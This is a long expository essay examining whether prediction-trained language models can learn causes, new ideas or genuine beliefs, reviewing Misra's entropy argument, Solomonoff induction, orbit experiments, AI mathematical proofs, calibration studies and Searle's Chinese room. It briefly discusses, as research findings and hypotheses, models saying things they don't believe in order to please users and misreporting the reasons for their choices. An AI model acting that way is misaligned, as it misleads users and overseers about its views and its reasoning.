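Pretraining gives a network text that people have already written and rewards it only for predicting that text. In March 2026 Vishal Misra argued, in an essay and on the a16z podcast, that such training can lead neither to knowledge of causes nor to fundamentally new ideas. The argument has three steps:

1. Training minimises log loss, which comes from Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a source's outputs are.
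2. A network trained this way learns the statistics of the outputs but not the program that produces them. The length of the shortest such program is a different quantity, called Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A language model can therefore move around within what it has learned, but it can't create a new representation of the world.

Misra illustrates the difference with the number π. Its digits look random, and someone who heard them one by one could not guess the next. Yet a short formula, 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), generates them all.

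Misra's example of someone creating a new representation is Einstein. In 1887 Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found nothing. Lorentz and FitzGerald kept the aether theory by proposing that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein gave up the old assumptions instead. Misra thinks a language model would have treated such results as anomalies, because almost all its training data would have supported the old theory. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses general relativity to argue similarly that models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing explanatory hypotheses.

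Misra is right that pretraining minimises log loss. Whether this leaves the program out is much less clear.

### Entropy and the shortest program

The entropy of a source is the average log loss of a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

For digits that are random and equally likely, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits per digit.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million fair coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to print most strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand of those strings has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

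Kolmogorov complexity is not quite the measure Misra needs, because the coin flips have enormous complexity even though the mechanism behind them is trivial and nearly all the bits describe noise. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, discuss refinements of the theory that separate the meaningful information in a string from the rest.

The two measures are also closely related. If a program can compute the source's probabilities, then

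H(P) ≤ average of K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c,

where K(P) is the length of the shortest description of the source and c is a small constant. The lower limit holds because the shortest programs form a code, and Shannon proved that no code can be shorter on average than the entropy. For the upper limit, a program can contain a description of the source followed by a code for the particular string, which takes about −log₂ P(x) bits. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes the difference between the two averages as an unimportant constant. Suppose a source takes 1,000 bits to describe and produces a million tokens with an entropy of 2 bits each. The average complexity of its output is then between 2,000,000 and about 2,001,000 bits.

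For Misra's purposes, though, the constant is important, because those 1,000 bits are the mechanism.

The example of π works against the argument. On the podcast, Misra calls the Shannon entropy of its digits infinite, but entropy is a property of a source, not of a fixed sequence, and a source that always prints π has zero entropy. The 3.32 bits per digit are the loss of a predictor that gives every digit equal probability. Over 1,000 digits, a predictor that ran the formula would have a loss about 3,322 bits lower, so log loss heavily rewards finding the program.

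However, it doesn't reward the program more than a memorised list that covers all the digits in the training data. Their predictions differ only on later digits. Which one a network learns depends on other things, such as the bias towards simple functions that training seems to have.

### A predictor that averages over programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that builds this preference into its prior. It is a Bayesian average in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so one that is 10 bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as probable. The predictor gives a string x the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it:

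M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output starts with x.

As data come in, programs that contradict them drop out, and the rest determine the forecast.

As noted earlier, the extra loss compared with predicting from the true source is at most −log₂ of that source's prior probability, which here is the length of the true program. If a 500-bit program generates the data, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 500 bits more than a predictor that uses that program from the start, however long the sequence. Its forecasts must therefore eventually become almost as good as the program's. Good prediction and finding the program go together here because log loss measures success and program length sets the prior.

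No computer can run this predictor, because it would have to find out what every program eventually prints, including programs that never stop. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's stronger conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the predictor's optimality properties.

Networks can still learn something from training based on Solomonoff's idea. *Learning Universal Predictors*, from Google DeepMind, trained several kinds of network to predict the outputs of random programs, which were written in a tiny language with seven instructions and run for up to 1,000 steps each. Larger networks predicted better, and every kind beat a benchmark calculated from the programs. That benchmark is only a loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, so beating it doesn't show how close the networks came to that predictor. Transformers trained on these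 outputs also did slightly better than guessing on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

In another experiment, the team used random sources for which it could calculate the exact Bayesian forecasts. The largest transformers matched these forecasts on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, but failed to match them at 1,024. A network that had learned the whole procedure could have kept applying it to the longer sequences. LSTMs did better at that length.

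Ordinary pretraining doesn't explicitly favour short programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) builds a more careful version of Misra's case on this point. It accepts that a network could learn a limited procedure like Solomonoff's, and argues only that minimising log loss doesn't guarantee this. That is correct, but much weaker than the claim that deep learning does not learn the program. Changing the training objective may not be enough either. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) designed an objective that favours short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, it favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find it from random starting weights.

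In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) identify a more serious weakness. They prove that a small departure from the ideal does little harm on average over the training distribution, but that the harm in a rare environment can grow in inverse proportion to its prior probability. For example, suppose one binary sequence in a million begins with a certain opening. A predictor that guessed at random for the 10,000 symbols after that opening would add at most 0.01 bits to its average loss per sequence. But in a world where every sequence began that way, it would be useless for those 10,000 symbols.

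Misra's worry may be right in this respect. The Michelson–Morley result would take up a tiny share of any collection of physics texts, so a model could misjudge its implications with almost no increase in its training loss.

### Observation, intervention and text

Even a perfect predictor may lack causal knowledge. The urn that gains a ball of the drawn colour and the coin with an unknown bias produce sequences with the same probabilities, so passive prediction can't distinguish the two mechanisms. After one red ball or one head, the forecast of another is 2/3 in both cases. The forecasts differ when someone sets the first result deliberately. If someone picks out a red ball and returns it with a second one, the probability that the next draw is red is still 2/3, because the urn's contents have changed. If someone places the coin heads up by hand, the forecast for the next toss stays at 1/2,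 because this is no evidence about the coin's bias.

Misra relies on a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to a drug, its levels are:

- Association: how often do patients who take the drug recover?
- Intervention: how often would patients recover if someone gave the drug to all of them?
- Counterfactual: would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it?

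Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80 percent of them but only 20 percent of the mild cases. The drug raises recovery from 40 to 50 percent in severe cases and from 80 to 90 percent in mild ones. In the hospital's records, 58 percent of treated patients recovered and 72 percent of untreated ones did, so the drug looks harmful. But if everyone took it, 70 percent would recover, compared with 60 percent if nobody did.

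A randomised trial would reveal those last two figures, but it would not answer the counterfactual question. The drug might save 10 patients in 100 and harm none, or save as many as 35 and prevent 25 others from recovering. So it was responsible for between a seventh and half of the recoveries among the patients who took it.

Misra places deep learning at the level of association, which is fair for a network trained only on the hospital's records. But a language model is also trained on reports of trials. To predict the sentence that gives a trial's result, it has to learn what happened when someone intervened. It learns this as an association between words that describe an intervention. Texts also contain physical laws, explanations of mechanisms, and the method for correcting the records for severity. A model that has learned these can answer many questions at the higher levels.

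Text cannot report the result of an experiment that nobody has performed or settle a counterfactual question that the available evidence leaves open. It can also repeat a mistaken causal claim thousands of times. The same limits apply to a person who learns only by reading. A system that can run experiments avoids some of them, but this ability comes from its tools and later training as well as from the text it was trained on.

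Observations alone are sometimes enough to learn what causes what. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a transformer trained to forecast several time series reveals which past values directly influence each next value. Researchers can find these influences by measuring how sensitive its forecasts are to each input. Such proofs usually assume that no hidden factor affects several of the series. The hospital's records are misleading when they leave out severity because severity is then a hidden factor of this kind.

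### Planets without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict planets' positions, using 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

Kepler could predict orbits too, from the fact that they are ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force between any two bodies, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out which kind of knowledge the transformer had, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of forces. They then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its new predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for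 each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law every time.

In these simulations a planet's mass has practically no effect on its path, so no predictor could infer the mass from positions. One objection is that this made the task unfair, but Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two correct force values for each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed too.

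Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the transformer received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. When they replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added some noise in training, what the network learned depended on how much of the past it could use:

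| Positions available | Accuracy of decoding the force (R²) | Accuracy of decoding the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network did what Kepler did when it had a long memory, which improved its predictions. It computed the force when its memory held only two positions. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because two positions fix a planet's current motion, so the network only has to calculate how gravity changes it. Any accurate predictor with so short a memory must compute something close to the force. Liu and colleagues also knew from Newtonian mechanics that two positions would be enough.

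Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and concluded that the test itself had destroyed the evidence. They found that the extra training made the network discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance from the sun. When they instead used a linear probe, which left the weights unchanged, they recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after extra training.

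Both sides could be right, because the network may contain the information without using it to learn a new task. A probe measures whether the information is present, while Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether it guides new learning. A physicist who knew Newton's law would use it when asked to calculate a force. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't ensure a reusable law, but modest changes to the input and memory made such a difference that it is poor evidence that prediction can't lead to one.

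Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions in five solar systems and a few of the force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of each model's estimates of the remaining values were poor.

*Unsatz* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which AI systems had to write a program that reproduced the behaviour of a simulated world. Only 230 of 692 final programs, a third, passed hidden tests. Of those 230, 171 had the same dependences between variables as the world's true program, so the systems often found the causal structure when they succeeded. They rarely found the exact law, because in 200 of the 230 at least one dependence used different kinds of mathematical terms from those in the true program.

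### New proofs and new ideas

In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* still said AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, although an AI model had disproved the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in May. By the end of November, AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been found with AI. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, so no training text can have contained its proof.

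The Unique Games Conjecture is more informative about new ideas. It concerns problems with many constraints, each of which links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard, which in practice means hopelessly slow in the worst case, to tell whether some choice of values satisfies almost all the constraints or no choice satisfies more than a few. A proof needs a construction that translates a problem already known to be hard into constraints of this kind. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction.

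Misra discussed a similar case on the podcast. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had used language models on a problem about routes that visit every point once. The models found solutions for one odd number after another while keeping notes on what worked, and Knuth supplied the general proof. Misra thought the models had already learned the relevant mathematics and only had to find the right connection.

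One could say the same of the Unique Games proof, but only by stretching "what the models had learned" to include a construction that was new to a specialist. Unless someone defines in advance what the models had learned, any success can be attributed to it. The claim then has the same defect as a Bayesian theory whose prior anyone can adjust after seeing the data.

These proofs do not refute the narrower claim that language models cannot change a field's basic assumptions to fit the evidence, as Einstein did in physics. The proofs start from accepted axioms and settle questions that mathematicians had posed. Misra's *Talks & Media* page lists an essay from February 2026, before the autumn results, whose title makes a related distinction: "AI Can Prove Theorems. It Can't Pick Which Ones Matter."

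Kolmogorov complexity doesn't help draw this line. A short program could list every possible proof in order of length until it reached one of the Riemann hypothesis. The first such proof therefore has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, even though the program would take an extremely long time to find it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the general problem. By either Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure, computation can't add meaningful information to what it starts with, yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, and programs such as AlphaZero learn strategy by playing against themselves.

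The new proofs also depend on more than next-token prediction. Today's leading systems have also been trained with reinforcement learning, and they can reason at great length, make many attempts and have a proof checker verify the results. Pretraining gives them their knowledge and first guesses, but the rest of the process can find and use improbable ideas. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing down a useful construction on each attempt. The model assigns the construction a very low probability, but in ten million attempts it will almost certainly produce it several times, and a reliable checker can identify it. Further training on the successes then makes similar ideas more probable.

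The pull of majority opinion in the training text does not necessarily keep a model from reaching new ideas. An idea's low probability is an obstacle to a system that makes one prediction, but much less of one to a system that can search and test. Testing is far easier in mathematics than in physics, where it may require an experiment that takes years.

Misra's proposed test would be a fairer trial of the claim about new representations, but it needs a more precise design. Einstein published special relativity, which explains the Michelson–Morley result, in 1905 and general relativity in 1915, so text up to 1911 would already include special relativity. Misra also lists black holes and gravitational lensing among the clues available to Einstein, but physicists worked out both in their modern form from general relativity. A strict cut-off would leave far less text than today's models train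 on, so a model might fail for lack of data. Nearly every physicist alive in 1905 would also have failed the test, but a success would be hard for Misra to explain away.

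## Whether a model's probabilities are degrees of belief

A language model's probabilities measure how likely each piece of text is to come next, which is different from how likely a claim is to be true. A model could have a one-in-a-million chance of writing down a useful construction without doubting that the construction works. Researchers often describe a model's probabilities as its confidence or its beliefs. Whether they are right depends on which probabilities they mean and on what a belief is.

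### Four quantities

| Quantity | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | The next piece of text | "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 after "The capital of France is" |
| Belief state | The hidden state of whatever produces the text | There is a 90 percent chance that the writer is well informed |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the model's words are about | The model writes "I am 99 percent sure" |
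| Credence | The truth of a proposition | A degree of belief of 0.99 that Paris is the capital of France |

In the first example, the 0.4 not assigned to Paris may reflect uncertainty about wording rather than doubt about Paris. Suppose the model gives a total of 0.399 to words such as "a" and "located", which could begin "a city of two million people" or "located on the Seine", and only 0.001 to other cities. Paris then has 0.6/0.601, or 99.8 percent, of the probability given to continuations that name a city straight away.

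A model can also give an answer a high probability without having a high degree of belief that the answer is true. Suppose the prompt is a quiz transcript in which a contestant has got every capital wrong so far, and the host now asks for the capital of Australia. A good predictor will give "Sydney" a high probability, and its belief state will include the likelihood that the contestant is badly informed. Neither number is a degree of belief that Sydney is the capital.

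In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence in the meanings of their answers instead of in tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model correctly answers, for example, about 70 percent of the questions on which its confidence is 70 percent. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, although nobody had trained them for this.

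Their explanation starts from log loss. If a model is right only 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent, it could reduce its log loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its most probable answer. Pretraining should find this easy improvement, provided that the network can predict in advance which answer it is likely to give. When models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they usually couldn't predict this, and their calibration worsened. Calibration also often worsened after training that rewards preferred answers, because such training no longer minimises log loss.

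Calibration helps a user decide whether to trust a model's answer, but a calibrated probability isn't necessarily a degree of belief. A model could achieve calibration by imitating people who are careful about what they claim.

### Keeling and Street on credences

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They argue that these attributions aren't just shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, not only in claims about which token follows which. They also argue that many researchers want more than useful numbers from a model. These researchers want to build honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own uncertainty from one that imitates a humble expert. That distinction requires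 the model to have some uncertainty of its own. This is a convincing account of what those researchers mean, though the researchers could still be wrong about the models.

Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state, of the same kind as a person's, that combines with desires to cause behaviour. They think it plausible that models have such states. A model can move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are might explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can also use a model's internal vectors to classify statements as true or false with better-than-chance accuracy. Keeling and Street reply that a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like signal for "true" or "false" need not come in degrees. They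 conclude that the evidence is inconclusive.

They also doubt the three usual ways of measuring credences. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is, but a program picks the tokens of the reply at random, so the answer might be 95 percent one time and 80 percent the next.

Another method is to repeat a question and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, its credence is supposedly about 0.95. But the count depends on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature, which exaggerates or flattens the differences between probabilities. If two answers have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at the usual temperature of 1, the first rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street accept that using the temperature from training and sampling from all the tokens avoids this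 distortion, but they object that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should then match a credence.

The third method reads the credence off the token probabilities. Suppose a model receives the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and its next-token probabilities are:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other words for yes | 0.20 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.10 |
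| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.08 |

The model's credence could be 0.50, if only "Yes" counts, or 0.70, if every word for yes counts. Dividing 0.70 by the 0.80 total for yes and no gives 0.875. All three rules ignore "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and it is unclear how to combine a 12 percent chance of "probably" with a 70 percent chance of yes. Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

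These objections rule out equating any one of these numbers with a credence. They are much weaker against using the numbers as evidence of credences, since people's reports of their own confidence also vary from one occasion to the next. Nakkiran and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing explanation with a theory that predicts when the frequency of a base model's answers will match its accuracy, but the theory doesn't connect that frequency to a mental state.

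### Three views of belief

Whether a model has the mental state in question depends on what a belief is. Three views are prominent:

- Functional role: a belief is a state that guides inference and action in the right way. Someone who believes it is raining will conclude that the streets are wet and, if they want to stay dry, take an umbrella.
- Internal representation: a belief is a particular internal state that represents a proposition and that the system uses in the right way.
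- The intentional stance: a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's statement that any such system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested part of the functional view. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with the option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second, and its effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty. They also altered the internal vectors of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the vectors towards low confidence made the model abstain 66.5 percent of the time, while pushing them towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0 percent.

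The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. Kumaran and colleagues found the direction for "confidence" by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was weak. Pushing along that direction may therefore make abstaining less probable directly, without changing any assessment of the answer. The first result avoids this problem because the model could not abstain when they measured its confidence. It is good evidence that something like confidence guides at least one kind of decision, but a belief should guide many kinds of decision, as well as inferences.

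The representational view requires researchers to identify the state itself. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024. The candidate states should generally be true, cohere with one another, occur across different subjects and guide the system's output. An early probe for truth did badly on sentences containing a negation, so it had not detected truth in general. Later researchers found a signal in larger models that works across several sets of statements, and altering it changes whether a model treats a statement as true. However, researchers still do not agree that any model has states that meet all four conditions.

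Friedman and Duede add that a probe can't distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance changes with the practical situation, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations. Telling them apart therefore requires observing behaviour in many situations.

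Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this in a limited way. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas. The questions included whether a patient has kidney disease and which player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf. For each case they used 16 prompts, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the prompts and used this number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

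Some of the decisions were equivalent. If missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to test any patient whose probability of having it is above one third. The same threshold applies to a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet, but the strongest models largely treated equivalent decisions alike. For the best models, one stated probability also had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is a good practical answer to Keeling and Street's worry about stated confidence.

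On Dennett's view, these results are strong evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about simple yes-or-no matters. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A sceptic who thinks belief requires a particular internal state would have good reason to deny it, since the experiment didn't look for one.

A model may also be predictable without being able to say what drives its choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between options such as two drugs that differed in safety, efficacy and two other attributes. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of new ones. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one the formula identified only 61 percent of the time. People misreport their reasons too, so this is a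 better argument against trusting models' explanations than against the view that models have beliefs.

### Beliefs and desires together

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes recovered the contents of each square from the network's internal vectors with an error rate of 1.7 percent, and when researchers altered the encoded board, the predicted moves changed to match. Goldstein and Levinstein also say that the belief states found in small transformers are in effect credences about the source. That description fits the mathematics, but the experiments on those transformers showed the states guiding only token predictions.

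A belief also has to combine with desires to produce action. Taking an umbrella is evidence that someone believes it will rain, but only if they want to stay dry. Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence for this combination comes from coding agents, which break a goal into parts, write programs, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the current state of the code.

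They also give several reasons for doubt. The user supplies the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Training on human preferences may have produced a patchwork of habits instead of a unified set of aims. The most serious reason is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing a stable goal.

The first two reasons are weak, because employees pursue goals that someone else set and people with amnesia still have beliefs. Instability is a more serious problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or one stable desire, such as to please the user, might explain all the different behaviour, in which case a model would sometimes say things it doesn't believe in order to please. The second reply risks explaining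 everything, because almost any output could please some user. It needs independent evidence of the desire, just as a Bayesian theory needs independent evidence of its prior.

Smolin and Wilder's results give the first reply some support. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So separate conversations can lead to different beliefs, although conversations with the same model still tend to agree.

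### Association or inference

A system could also have thoughts about the world without reasoning from one to another. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. In association, one thought brings up another, as "Paris" may bring up "France", whereas in inference a thinker moves from premises to a conclusion and can respond to reasons for or against that step.

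Gottlieb and colleagues propose testing whether a transition between thoughts is associative by looking at what can change it. Someone who was sick after eating a certain fish may feel ill at its smell, even after learning that poison was to blame. Reasons don't break this association, but two kinds of conditioning can. In extinction, the two things repeatedly occur apart until the link fades, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes with food. In counterconditioning, a reward or punishment gives the link a new value. If only conditioning can change a transition, it is probably associative.

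They then consider three ways of changing a language model's behaviour. Further pretraining resembles extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" once it is trained on enough ordinary text. Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, since low scores discourage a response. Changing the temperature doesn't act on any particular transition.

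Conversation is the difficult case, because a model often changes its answer when a user gives it a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that in-context learning doesn't look much like association. But they argue that a thinker can act for a reason only if it believes the reason, that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, and that the weights don't change during a conversation. They conclude that a conversation can't give a model the belief it would need to respond rationally.

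The argument depends on the doubtful claim about weights. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish lasting representations in the weights from temporary ones in a model's activity as it processes a prompt, and count a change in the temporary ones as a change of belief. A person who hears a phone number, uses it and forgets it a minute later surely believed for that minute that it was the right number. If beliefs can be temporary, a model can acquire one from a prompt, and conversation may be rational after all.

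Association also poorly explains how the best models reason in writing. In the ProteinWorld problems, which use made-up names and new numbers, models with a reasoning mode applied Bayes' rule almost exactly. They can't have stored links between those premises and conclusions. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that each step is still an association, but a chain of steps that reliably follows a general rule has much of what distinguishes inference from association. Their account is more plausible for quick answers that follow a familiar phrase.

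### What Bayesian coherence adds

Beliefs don't have to be perfectly coherent, because people's credences often break the rules of probability. After reading a description of a politically active woman, many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but nobody concludes that these people have no beliefs about her. The contradictions that researchers have found among models' probabilities therefore don't prove that models lack beliefs. Some coherence is still necessary. If a system's answers and decisions about rain were unrelated to one another, we would have no reason to attribute any belief about rain to it.

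Coherence is not sufficient for belief either. A simple weather program might use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of rain from the air pressure and print the result. Its probabilities could be coherent, and its internal state carries information about rain, but the program only prints a number and doesn't use that state for any further inference or action. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't help to predict the output either, because the program has no aims and its formula already gives the result.

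Coherent descriptions are also easy to find. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) describes how to interpret a system's internal states as Bayesian priors that change consistently with new observations, and notes that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

Coherence is better evidence of belief when it connects different kinds of behaviour. If a model says that a patient has a 40 percent chance of kidney disease, it should recommend a test when the threshold for testing is one third, and accept a bet on the disease at odds of two to one. Smolin and Wilder found this kind of agreement in the strongest models. The weather program could show a little of it if it also controlled a garden sprinkler, but a person's belief that it will rain can also affect what they wear, when they travel and what they tell their friends.

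## Whether a system trained on text can mean anything

A person's belief that it will rain is about rain. A weather program's forecast of rain is also about rain, even if the program has no beliefs. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) defines it as the feature of certain mental states that directs them at objects and states of affairs.

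Intentionality is the property of being about something. Despite the name, it covers more than purposes. A memory of Paris and a fear of getting lost there are about Paris, just as an intention to visit is. Intentionality also differs from consciousness. Someone can feel anxious without being anxious about anything, so a conscious state can lack intentionality, and a map of Paris is about something but isn't conscious.

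A map of Paris is about Paris only because people made it and use it that way, which is called derived intentionality. A thought about Paris seems to have original intentionality, since it is about Paris without anyone having to interpret it. Some intentionality must be original, because otherwise every interpreter would need a further interpreter. The sentences a language model produces have at least derived intentionality, since people read and understand them. The dispute is over whether anything in a model, or anything it produces, has meaning that doesn't depend on a reader.

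One test case is a wheel with three positions that repeatedly prints a 0, a 1 and a random digit, as in the earlier example. Engineers train a transformer only on the printed digits. If it comes to encode belief states, as similar small transformers did, a researcher can read from its vector after 01 that the wheel is now in the random position. That vector could be about the wheel, about the statistics of the digits, or about nothing until the researcher interprets it.

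### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and colleagues had written at Yale to answer questions about stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories.

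Searle imagines a room whose operator knows no Chinese. The operator receives batches of Chinese writing and has a rulebook in English, which explains what symbols to hand out in response to what others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to the operator, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols that go out are answers as good as a native speaker's. The operator still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* presents the reasoning roughly like this:

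1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives any system running it an understanding of Chinese.
2. Someone could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle published a broader version, in which the room serves as support for the third premise:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they operate on symbols by their form and not their meaning.
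2. Human minds have contents, which are meaningful.
3. Syntax, the formal handling of symbols, is not enough to produce meaning and does not constitute it.
4. Therefore, no program is enough by itself to produce a mind.

Searle answered objections that were raised when he presented the argument at several universities. One of them, the systems reply, holds that the operator is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the operator could memorise the rulebook and do the calculations mentally. He argues that the operator would then contain the whole system but still not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

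This answer relies on the operator's ignorance of Chinese, which doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a response by the philosopher David Cole, who imagines asking the room questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe the operator. If running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to a second mind with its own apparent memories, and the operator need not be aware of it. But Searle is right that this doesn't prove a second mind exists, and that anyone who believes in one needs a reason other than the good answers.

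The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, which connect its symbols to the world. Searle thinks this concedes the main point, that handling symbols is not enough. Searle also thinks the reply fails because the operator could sit inside the robot, receive the camera's output as more meaningless symbols and send out others that happen to move the legs. Jerry Fodor objected that this rules out only connections that run through an operator. Some other causal connection to the world might still give the symbols meaning, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew which.

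In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines replacing the neurons with water pipes, whose valves an operator opens and closes. He argues that neither the operator nor the pipes would understand Chinese, just as a simulated rainstorm would not make anyone wet. In his view, understanding depends on the brain's power to cause mental states, which a copy of its formal structure would lack.

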